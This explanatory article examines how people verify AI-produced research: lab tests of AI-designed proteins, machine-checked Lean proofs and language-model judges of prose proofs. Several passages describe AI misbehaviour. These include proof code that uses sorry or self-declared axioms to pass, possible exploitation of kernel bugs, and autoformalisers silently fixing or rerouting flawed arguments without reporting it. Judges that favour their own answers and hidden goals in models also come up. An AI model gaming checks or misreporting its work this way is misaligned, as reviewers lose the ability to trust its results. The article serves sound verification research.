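OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, gives an idea of how good such scores are. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that the protein company Onava made and tested 322 candidates and detected binding in 35 (10.9%).

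All 322 had passed the computational selection, so its precision was about 11%, or roughly one binder for every nine designs tested. These figures don't give the selection's recall, because Onava did not test the rejected designs.

Results also differed widely between targets, which the average doesn't show. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 hits for one target, then 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each, the success rate ranged from about 28% to under 2%. The computed scores were evidently much more useful for some targets than for others, and only the laboratory results could have shown which.

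The starting point of a design also matters. In a second set of experiments, GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. That rate is much higher, but a higher base rate would be expected because the starting proteins already had a suitable structure.

These percentages also do not reliably rank different systems, because the trials used different sets of targets and OpenAI's own figures show how much the target matters. 凤凰网 notes that RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reached 19% in its original paper. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which Claude operated existing design tools by itself. Two outside companies made the proteins and measured the results, and 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, according to Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*.

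A lead in a computed test doesn't establish a lead in the laboratory. In a computed test of designing proteins around a required fragment, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%. Nobody has yet confirmed the internal model's advantage by experiment. The laboratory trial used a different model, GPT-6.2, which scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the computed test.

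Experiments can be inconclusive. One of Anthropic's sixteen targets produced no usable measurements because the protein clumped together. Even a clear result may answer only part of the question. Binding is an early step towards a drug, as oaoage points out, and researchers still have to test whether a protein is stable, safe and active in the body. They also have to check that it binds specifically to the intended target, since a protein that sticks to nearly everything would also pass a simple binding test.

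### Research without a test

Some research questions can't be settled by a program or an experiment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this difficulty in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and Carlsmith asks which parts of it people could evaluate if AI systems did the work.

Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical work involves experiments on AI systems, and he thinks people can evaluate it much as they evaluate other experimental science. They can rerun an experiment, change its conditions and see whether the result holds. Conceptual work includes deciding which dangers to take seriously and whether a set of safety measures would be enough. Carlsmith regards this as much harder to evaluate, because there is usually no experimental feedback or proof to check,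 and the experts disagree.

The two kinds of work often appear in the same project. Suppose an AI system proposes a method for finding hidden goals in other models. Researchers can train some models to have hidden goals, then measure how often the method finds them and how often it raises a false alarm on ordinary models. But they want to use the method on models that developed hidden goals without anyone intending it, and those goals may look quite different from the ones trained in deliberately. More trials on the deliberately trained models would make the detection rate more precise but wouldn't show whether it carries over. To show that, the researchers need an argument about how the two kinds of model resemble each other, and someone has to judge whether the argument is good.

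## Proofs checked by machine

A program can check an entire mathematical proof if someone first writes it in a language precise enough to leave nothing out. This translation used to be slow. Thomas Hales led a project to write such a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The work took about 20 person-years and produced 500,000 lines, according to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). AI systems now do most of this translation, which mathematicians call *autoformalisation*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had generated in 11 days.

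A candidate answer may arrive as a paper with accompanying code for the proof assistant Lean. The reviewer has to work out how much of the paper the code proves.

### A statement, a proof and a kernel

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Here is a very short one:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement is everything before the symbol `:=`. It means that for any propositions P and Q, if h is a proof of "P and Q", then "Q and P" is true. The proof comes after the symbol. The second half of h, written `h.2`, is a proof of Q, the first half is a proof of P, and the brackets join them in that order.

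Lean treats a statement as a *type*, or kind of object, and its proofs as objects of that type. Lean checks a proof just by confirming that an expression has the right type. A small program called the *kernel* does this by applying fixed rules to each piece of the expression. If the brackets held `h.1` and then `h.2`, they would form a proof of "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it because it has the wrong type.

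Real proofs would be far too long to write this way, so people and AI systems mostly write *tactics*, commands that build the expression for them. A tactic can have bugs, but the kernel checks the finished expression no matter what produced it. Proofs can also cite Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which Hales says has nearly 300,000 theorems.

Passing the proof checker certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms used in the proof. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn mathematicians in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the statement may still not mean what they think it means.

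How thoroughly a reviewer should check the code depends on where it came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest code, which may contain mistakes, from malicious code, which tries to mislead the user or exploit bugs. For honest code, it is enough that Lean shows its usual pair of blue ticks beside the theorem. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs are classed as malicious, so they need further checks. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking four questions about such code before believing that Lean has verified a result.

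### Does the statement match the problem?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement has to require a, b and c all to be positive, because excluding only the case where all three are 0 would still allow 1³ + 0³ = 1³.

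Someone trying to prove the theorem would easily notice this mistake, because no proof would compile. The mistake would be more dangerous if someone had asked a model to either prove or disprove the theorem, because the model could submit a machine-checked disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem in which every step is correct.

Misstatements matter most when they make the proof easier. A formal version may leave out part of a claim, add an assumption or cover only some values of a parameter. Its assumptions may even contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. For example, the assumption that x is a real number with a negative square implies the Riemann hypothesis. Logicians call such a theorem *vacuous*. Lean's conventions can also cause misstatements, since 3 − 5 equals 0 in its natural numbers, and dividing by 0 gives 0.

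A reviewer can look for these faults without reading the proof. She can try simpler cases with known answers and look for an example that satisfies every assumption. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, automates part of this work by searching for counterexamples and scoring how well the formal and written versions match.

For many theorems, a reviewer has to read much less code than the kernel checks. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites work by Kallel and El Louadi on another set of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to audit were a small fraction of the checked code. The proportion depends on how many of the necessary definitions are already in Mathlib. Several of those needed to state the Hodge conjecture are missing, so one proposed Lean statement of it depends on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. An error in any of the definitions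 could change what the statement means.

The company Axiom Math has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is the fact that Axiom's code proves it.

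That evidence rules out some errors better than others. If a wrong definition removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if the definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would not expose the error.

Involving the paper's authors can make the reading manageable. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) places each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching phrase in the paper and marks those that the paper leaves unstated. An author can then confirm the assumptions one at a time without reading the Lean proof, which in one case was about 26,000 lines long. The system can also find errors in the paper. In a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that it could not repair without giving up the claim, though neither was a main result.

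### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it runs the tactics and passes the resulting proofs to the kernel. The reviewer should compile the proof herself, or ask someone with a big enough computer to do it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile, which it did after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated area from which it could not damage his files, because compiling Lean code can run other programs.

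A failure to compile doesn't necessarily mean the proof is wrong. Lean and Mathlib change often, and old code may not work with new versions. *Studying proof data with proof theory* moved several collections of proofs to the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. It lost 20% of the theorems in a sphere-packing project, 11% of a set of solutions to Putnam competition problems and 67% of a set from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A large project written by people, on a theorem of Lennart Carleson, lost 222 of its 4,898 theorems. The reviewer therefore needs to know exactly which versions the submitter used.

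### Which axioms does it use?

A Lean file can compile even if part of the proof is missing. The keyword `sorry` makes Lean accept a statement without a proof, which is useful while someone is still working on the proof. A submitter can also declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem itself.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which assesses answers to a set of mathematical challenge questions, found that some of the submitted Lean code used such devices. For three of the questions, the first correct solution had a correct written proof and no Lean code.

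The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Most work in Lean uses only three. One treats propositions as equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. If the proof contains a gap marked with `sorry`, the list also includes `sorryAx`. Hales points to a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that relates a version of the kind of logic Lean uses to standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinities. Someone who accepts those assumptions therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's rules.

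The list of axioms does not include assumptions written into the theorem's statement. Suppose a model settles Vaught's conjecture by assuming the continuum hypothesis. The list will show the hypothesis if the model declares it as an axiom. If the model instead makes it a condition of the theorem, the list will look normal, and only someone who reads the statement will notice the assumption.

The list of axioms a proof uses can also change when the theorem doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website whose owners asked Buzzard's four questions about their own 26 Lean files. One test theorem, about even numbers, used two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0, because the newer version relied on a different library proof of one small fact. The extra axiom was the axiom of choice, which is harmless. More seriously, 13 statements on the site went beyond what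 the files proved, although six kernels had accepted every file.

### Has an independent checker confirmed it?

If the kernel has a bug, it may accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. For years people found very few of these bugs, but AI models turned out to be good at finding them. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published two accounts of kernel bugs in August 2026.

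The bugs did not invalidate the existing proofs, because a bug affects only proofs that trigger it. There is also little sign that AI systems have exploited the bugs to avoid doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has seen no agent try this without explicit instructions, only publicity stunts designed to look as if one had. But the possibility makes a second check worthwhile, usually by exporting the finished proof and checking it with kernels that other people have written.

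de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command that reruns a proof through the official kernel and four others. Like Weyuker's two programs, the kernels could share a mistake, so one of the new ones, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own. Claude wrote both under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a computer scientist who works on Lean. The proof establishes that the rules con-leche enforces cannot lead to a contradiction if the set theory behind them is consistent.

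The guarantee still depends on the official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof, and on the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into a different programming language and prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The two versions use different compilers, so they are unlikely to share a compiler bug.

Con-leche was soon used to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites a joint announcement by two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib, which gives the proof's length as 17 million lines. It also cites an independent audit that replayed the proof through a kernel and examined the formal statement of the hypothesis. That statement takes only a few lines, because Mathlib already defines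 the zeta function.

The Lean manual recommends a tool called `comparator` for checking untrusted code. The reviewer supplies her own copy of the statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the tool checks that the submission proves that statement using only those axioms. She still has to make sure her copy matches the original problem.

### What OpenAI's code covered

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 show why a reviewer has to ask these questions about each result. Buzzard reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. In its notes, OpenAI puts the share of main results with some Lean code at roughly 42% and says that the results are at different stages of verification.

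Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. It seems to Buzzard that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalisations. A reader who saw only that the paper came with verified Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the conjecture.

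A smaller mismatch can come from omitting one requirement. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape made of points, edges and triangles. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) reports that the formal version omits this requirement, which OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Such an omission can strengthen or weaken a theorem, depending on where the requirement appears. A theorem about all two-dimensional complexes becomes more general without it, but a theorem that promises to construct one becomes easier to prove.

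OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A sign error would normally stop a formal proof from compiling, so these withdrawals illustrate the kind of mistake the kernel can catch. They don't establish the error rate among the other unformalised papers, because nobody had systematically checked those. Buzzard says that he has no reason to think the formalised papers would fail his tests, but that in many cases nobody has run them yet.

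Papers that OpenAI released in December 2026 construct "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, and so disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean checked the central theorem but not the papers' broader claims, so a reviewer still has to assess the written arguments for those.

### How often translations are faithful

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often a formal statement that compiles also has the intended meaning. They gave eight systems 227 university-level statements to translate into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and two models from different companies both judged it faithful. This procedure agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample. Most of its mistakes were rejections of faithful translations.

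Their own agent, which could use several tools, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed the judges. People then reviewed every translation that had compiled but been rejected. They found that real errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures, and mistakes by the judges for the other 5.7.

The agent's translations compiled more often mostly because it had access to the compiler's error messages, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled were not judged faithful. Error messages help a model write something that Lean accepts, but they contain nothing about what the person meant.

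Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 working in a single attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that the judge, GPT-5.2, had rejected. The judge was older than the models it was judging, and most of its rejections were wrong. The reviewers classified only 4 of the 54 as real errors, or about 1% of all 454 attempts, not counting any errors that the judge missed. Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, though Zhang and colleagues had validated the review procedure against human verdicts. University-level statements are easier to translate than many research problems, which may need definitions that Mathlib lacks.

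Widely used collections of formal problems have faults too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* examined five sets of Lean problems used to test AI systems, along with modified versions of them. Automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible faults. A mechanical check confirmed 398 of these, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that a theorem was vacuous. The others range from harmless oddities to real mistakes, so 4,833 is not a count of errors.

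Even a low rate of errors in the problem statements matters if the problems are hard. In a set of 1,000 open problems stated in Lean, 20 might contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove. A model that can solve 1% of the other 980 would submit about 10 real solutions and up to 20 proofs of misstated problems. Lean's kernel would correctly accept all of them, but as few as a third would answer the intended question. A reviewer could find the misstated problems by reading the accepted statements instead of the proofs.

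The website Left to Solve is trying something similar on a large scale. Anyone can direct an AI agent to one of its problems, and the site uses Lean to decide whether to accept the submitted proof. On one day in late November 2026, the site listed 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 had Lean statements. Agents had submitted 520 proofs that day, and 357 had passed.

None of the accepted proofs had solved an open problem. The site had 368 Lean proofs, mostly of known results, which it also invites agents to formalise. Many entries are variants of a well-known problem, some much easier than the original, so even an accepted proof of an unsolved entry may not settle the question in its title. Another 55,471 problems had no Lean statement yet, and each new statement could introduce a translation error.

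### When the paper and the code argue differently

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with the simple claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

A chatbot was asked to translate a faulty proof of an inequality into Lean. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0 while p(0) = 1. The first factor is also negative whenever x is below 1. Instead of translating this argument, the chatbot found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and used it to prove the inequality. The code compiled, which showed that the inequality was true but not that the original proof was correct.

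Autoformalisation can produce a valid Lean proof even when the written proof is wrong. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, so the AI can fix a mistake or take a different route without reporting it. If the written proof is wrong, the AI must do one of these to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a major result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that some solutions break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The announcement included a long paper and Lean code.

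One lemma in the paper bounds the size of the solution to a certain equation in terms of the size of the input function. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series of waves. Each wave has a frequency k, and bounds on more derivatives of the input force the high-frequency terms to shrink faster. Solving the equation removes one power of the frequency from this decay, and taking m derivatives of the output removes m more. With the paper's bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input, the remaining terms are no larger than a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³, and in two dimensions these have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs one more derivative. This makes its version of the lemma weaker, but it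 was still strong enough for the Lean proof of the final theorem.

The paper and the Lean proof also differ in how they bound pressure's contribution to the flow of energy. The paper cites a fairly deep theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses only a simpler case of that theorem, but its bound has an extra term as a result, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

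Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will stop, so no algorithm can translate every text faithfully. A reviewer with a single paper has an easier task, because she can ask its author what an ambiguous sentence means.

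*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Martin Vechev and his colleagues at ETH Zurich looked for such mismatches more widely and found inconsistencies across publications from OpenAI and Axiom Math and 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases the method in the paper differed from the one in the code. The group built a system called HumanLean to make formal proofs easier for people to read and compare with the paper. Human reviewers found no mismatches when it was tested on nine papers, a small sample.

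Cole also describes Buzzard's 38 cases as instances of the same problem, but they are more serious than a change of method, because Lean has not checked a theorem that the code never states. Code that proves the right theorem by a different route still shows that the theorem is true.

De Moura makes much the same distinction in reply to the audit. He told Cole that "mistakes in stating problems are serious", but he is less concerned about differences in how a proof is argued, because Lean has checked the proof in the code. He also doubts that another AI tool is the right remedy.

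He is right if the question is whether the theorem is true, and Bastounis and colleagues would agree. The written argument matters when people want to use it for something else. A mathematician who cites OpenAI's lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on a claim that the corresponding Lean theorem does not establish. Some also doubt that knowing a theorem is true is enough. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a community has to read and criticize a result before it becomes shared knowledge. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) says that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority.

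People sometimes formalise a proof to test the argument itself. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in 2020 to confirm one of his own proofs and which a team finished in July 2022. People who translate an argument by hand are likely to notice when a step fails and tell its author. An AI that only has to produce code that compiles may repair the step without reporting it, so a reviewer who cares about the written proof should look first at the places where the code differs from it.

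## Asking a language model to judge the answer

Many candidate answers are written in ordinary prose, with no program or formal proof to check them. The cheapest remaining option is to give a language model the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is right. This is affordable even for a thousand candidates, but researchers still have to find out how reliable the model's judgments are.

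### From one prompt to a validator

The simplest model judge is a single prompt. Son and colleagues used one as a baseline for their own validator. They told the model that it was an expert grader, warned it that another language model had written the proof, and asked for a score from 0 to 7, an explanation and a list of specific errors. Whoever runs the judge decides which scores count as a pass.

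Nie and colleagues built more elaborate validators from three checks. For *correctness*, the model judges whether the answer is accurate and complete. For *fact and logic*, it looks for false statements, bad arithmetic and faulty reasoning. For *cycle consistency*, it infers the question from the answer and compares that with the real question. Suppose the question is whether a distinct covering system can have only odd moduli, and the answer proves that no such system has fewer than ten moduli. The inferred question would probably include the number ten, which would show that the answer settles only part of the original.

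A model may give different verdicts on the same answer, so a validator can run each check several times from scratch, or show the model its own verdict and ask it to reconsider. The validator can then accept the answer if most verdicts are favourable, or only if all are. A pipeline runs the checks in order and rejects an answer as soon as it fails one. In Nie and colleagues' standard pipeline, an answer had to pass each of the three checks three times.

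### What the UQ validators achieved

Nie and colleagues chose the 500 questions in UQ from about three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites. They kept questions that were at least two years old and had plenty of views and votes. Models and then people removed those that were vague, easy or a matter of opinion.

The exam questions in the surrogate set came from Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of them correctly but was right about 65% of the time when it judged other models' answers. Nie and colleagues took this gap as a reason to build validators. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because a judge only has to accept or reject each answer. A judge that rejected every answer would probably have scored above 65%.

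Precision and recall are more informative. The counts in this table follow from the published rates for 500 answers, of which about 65 were correct.

| Validator | Accepted | Correct among those | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain question | 445 | 59 | 13% | 91% |
| Five models, majority vote | 328 | 59 | 18% | 91% |
| o3, plain question | 246 | 51 | 21% | 78% |
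| o3, pipeline with three repeats | 71 | 22 | 31% | 34% |
| o3, pipeline with five repeats | 61 | 16 | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both pipelines | 40 | 16 | 40% | 25% |

The pipeline made o3 a much better filter, but making it stricter did not reliably help. Increasing the repeats from three to five removed six correct answers and four wrong ones. In another comparison, o3 checked each answer for correctness five times. Accepting only answers that passed all five checks, instead of a majority, cut the correct answers accepted from 37 to 9 and left precision at about 26%. A majority vote of five models was also less precise than o3 alone.

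The best validator accepted 24 of the 435 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of 5.5%, and its recall was 24.6%. If 2% of the 500 answers were correct instead of 13%, 10 would be correct and 490 wrong. With the same error rates, the validator would accept about 2.5 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, so its precision would fall from 40% to about 8%.

That calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same on new questions, and they evidently didn't. Eight models each answered all 500 open questions, and the validator accepted 193 of the 4,000 answers, or 4.8%. Even the most precise validator had accepted 5.5% of wrong exam answers, so wrong answers to the open questions must have been less likely to pass. Nie and colleagues had tried the validators on 30 answered Stack Exchange questions and found their accuracy similar to that on the exam, but such a small set could easily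 miss a difference of this size.

Human reviewers checked answers the validator had accepted for 91 of the open questions and confirmed a correct answer for only 10. The true share may be higher, because reviewers can often refute a wrong answer faster than they can confirm a right one, so wrong answers were more likely to get a verdict. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the validator missed because its models were built for reasoning and not for searching the web.

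In a separate test on 25 of the open questions, human reviewers agreed with the validator on 92% to 100% of each model's answers. This is weak evidence that the validator is reliable, because for three of the four models the validator and the reviewers rejected every answer. The validator accepted three of the fourth model's answers, and the reviewers accepted one.

### What sways a judge

A judge can be influenced by things that have little to do with whether an answer is correct, such as which model wrote it. In Nie and colleagues' tests with simple prompts, Gemini rated its own answers much too generously compared with other models' answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The o3 pipeline removed most of this bias. With weaker validators, the bias changed the rankings so much that four of the five answering models came first under at least one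 validator.

A model may favour its own answers because it recognises its own style, or because it makes the same mistakes when judging as when answering. Using a judge from a different company helps with both, though models from different companies can still share a misconception.

Nie and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's preferences matched people's roughly 80% of the time, but the model could favour one of two answers because it was longer or because of the order in which they appeared. A longer proof may be more complete, so a judge that rewards length will often be right. It goes wrong when the extra text covers easy steps in detail and the hard step is still missing.

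Good writing can mislead a judge in much the same way. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find. People have often treated careless writing as a sign of careless thinking, but that sign is now much less useful. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested a judge on ten flawed proofs of research problems, and the judge caught eight. The two it missed contained false claims about unfamiliar mathematics, stated in a way that looked rigorous.

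Citations also make an answer more convincing, and a judge that can't look them up can't tell whether they are real. Automatic lookup only partly solves this. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), a citation checker matched a real reference to an unrelated paper on gravitational waves because an author's surname was similar, so the match was no evidence that the reference existed. Even when a cited paper exists, someone has to confirm that it contains the theorem and that the theorem's conditions hold.

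A reviewer can test a judge for these biases by taking an answer she knows is wrong and lengthening it, polishing the prose or adding an impressive reference. None of these changes improves the mathematics, so if the score rises, the judge is responding to length, style or citations.

### How current models grade proofs

The judge models in the UQ study are now old. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 888 model-written proofs at university and doctoral-exam level. Experts had marked each proof as valid or invalid. The last two columns of this table show the precision formula applied to the paper's results.

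| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Precision if half are valid | Precision if a tenth are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 27% | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 65% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 61% | 15% |

Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a weaker judge had given inconsistent verdicts, so these models would probably do better on an ordinary mixture of proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof but also most of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected more of both.

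A model can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% of the invalid proofs were both rejected and given an explanation that matched the experts' account of the error. A mathematician who relied on a wrong explanation to repair a proof could waste a lot of time. This is one reason to require critics to name a specific error, as some debate procedures do.

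*First Proof* is a project in which mathematicians supply problems from their own unpublished research and referee the answers that AI systems give. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) selected 16 of these answers on which the referees agreed. Thirteen were flawed, with 24 errors in total. When GPT-5.5 read each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the errors, and about three quarters of its objections matched one that a referee had made. Running it several more times found hardly any more errors.

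The same model did better when it first divided a proof into small modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and checked them separately. It found 66% of the errors without raising more false objections, and repeated checks raised this to 71%. Barkallah and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an olympiad proof in which one step shows that a set of numbers cannot contain both d and −d. A later step wrongly takes this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} is a counterexample. Placing the two statements side by side makes the mistake obvious, even though it is easy to miss when they are pages apart.

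In the most recent large comparison, *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, the smaller models Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna graded 137 proofs submitted for research-level problems in number theory as correct, partial or seriously flawed. Their grades matched the human experts' 66% of the time. Sonnet's matched most often, at 74%.

The errors were less serious than that figure suggests. Based on the published rates, the three models called a proof correct about 145 times and were right about 116 times, a precision of 80%. They accepted about 4% of the seriously flawed proofs and about a quarter of the partial ones, which had a smaller gap or proved only part of the result. They also marked down 28% of the correct proofs.

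Overall, these judges accepted 72% of the correct proofs and 12% of the rest. At the 13% base rate of the UQ surrogate set, those rates would give a precision of about 48%, compared with 40% for UQ's best validator. Their recall was also nearly three times as high. The two tests used different material, so this is only a rough sign of progress. The experts' grades could also be wrong, since only one person graded each part of a submission, with help from AI summaries.

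The Ramanujan models were worse at judging the code that came with the proofs. They agreed with the experts on 54% of it, no better than grading every piece "partial". Agreement rose to 63% when they were also given the results of running the code and written summaries of the code and the proof. With this extra material, they graded the proofs more strictly. Their false passes fell by about a third, but they also marked down more correct proofs, and their overall agreement with the experts on proofs did not improve.

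*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge AI-written proofs of 398 theorems from recent computer-science papers. A separate step first checked any cited results against their sources, and a proof then needed two favourable votes out of three. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, but if a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same proofs, the number of theorems with an accepted proof fell from 84 to 72 for one system and rose from 101 to 103 for another. A difference of ten theorems between two systems could therefore depend on the choice of judge.

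These theorems were already known to be true, so only the proofs could be wrong. With an open problem, the statement itself may be false, the judge can't rely on having seen the result before, and there is no reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap models graded proofs about as well as the strongest ones when they had a reference solution, although earlier work without one had found them about 10% less accurate. Any test that supplies a reference solution will therefore overstate how well judges would do on open problems.

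Outside pure mathematics, most tests measure how many errors a judge finds in a paper. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, with 29 known errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half the errors in a single reading, and Google's multi-step tool found 26. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information the paper needed. Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes on the page, and this presumably applies to a missing case in a proof too.

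### One objection or a majority?

Suppose a proof contains a subtle error that a judge finds 30% of the time. In five independent readings, the judge will find the error in a majority of them only about 16% of the time, but in at least one of them about 83% of the time, because the chance of missing it in all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A majority vote will therefore usually overrule the readings that found the error.

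Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority voting barely changed a judge's performance on olympiad proofs, whereas rejecting a proof after any reported error steadily improved performance. In their best method, the judge checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, this cut the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 32% to 16%, but it also lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

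The method works only if most objections are sound. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected although human graders had given them full marks. In nine, GPT-5 had found a serious error that the graders had missed, and in another nine, a minor one. The other two objections were nonsense. Of 20 objections from Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 were nonsense. A veto therefore suits a strong judge better than a weak one, and some apparent mistakes by strong judges are mistakes by the human graders.

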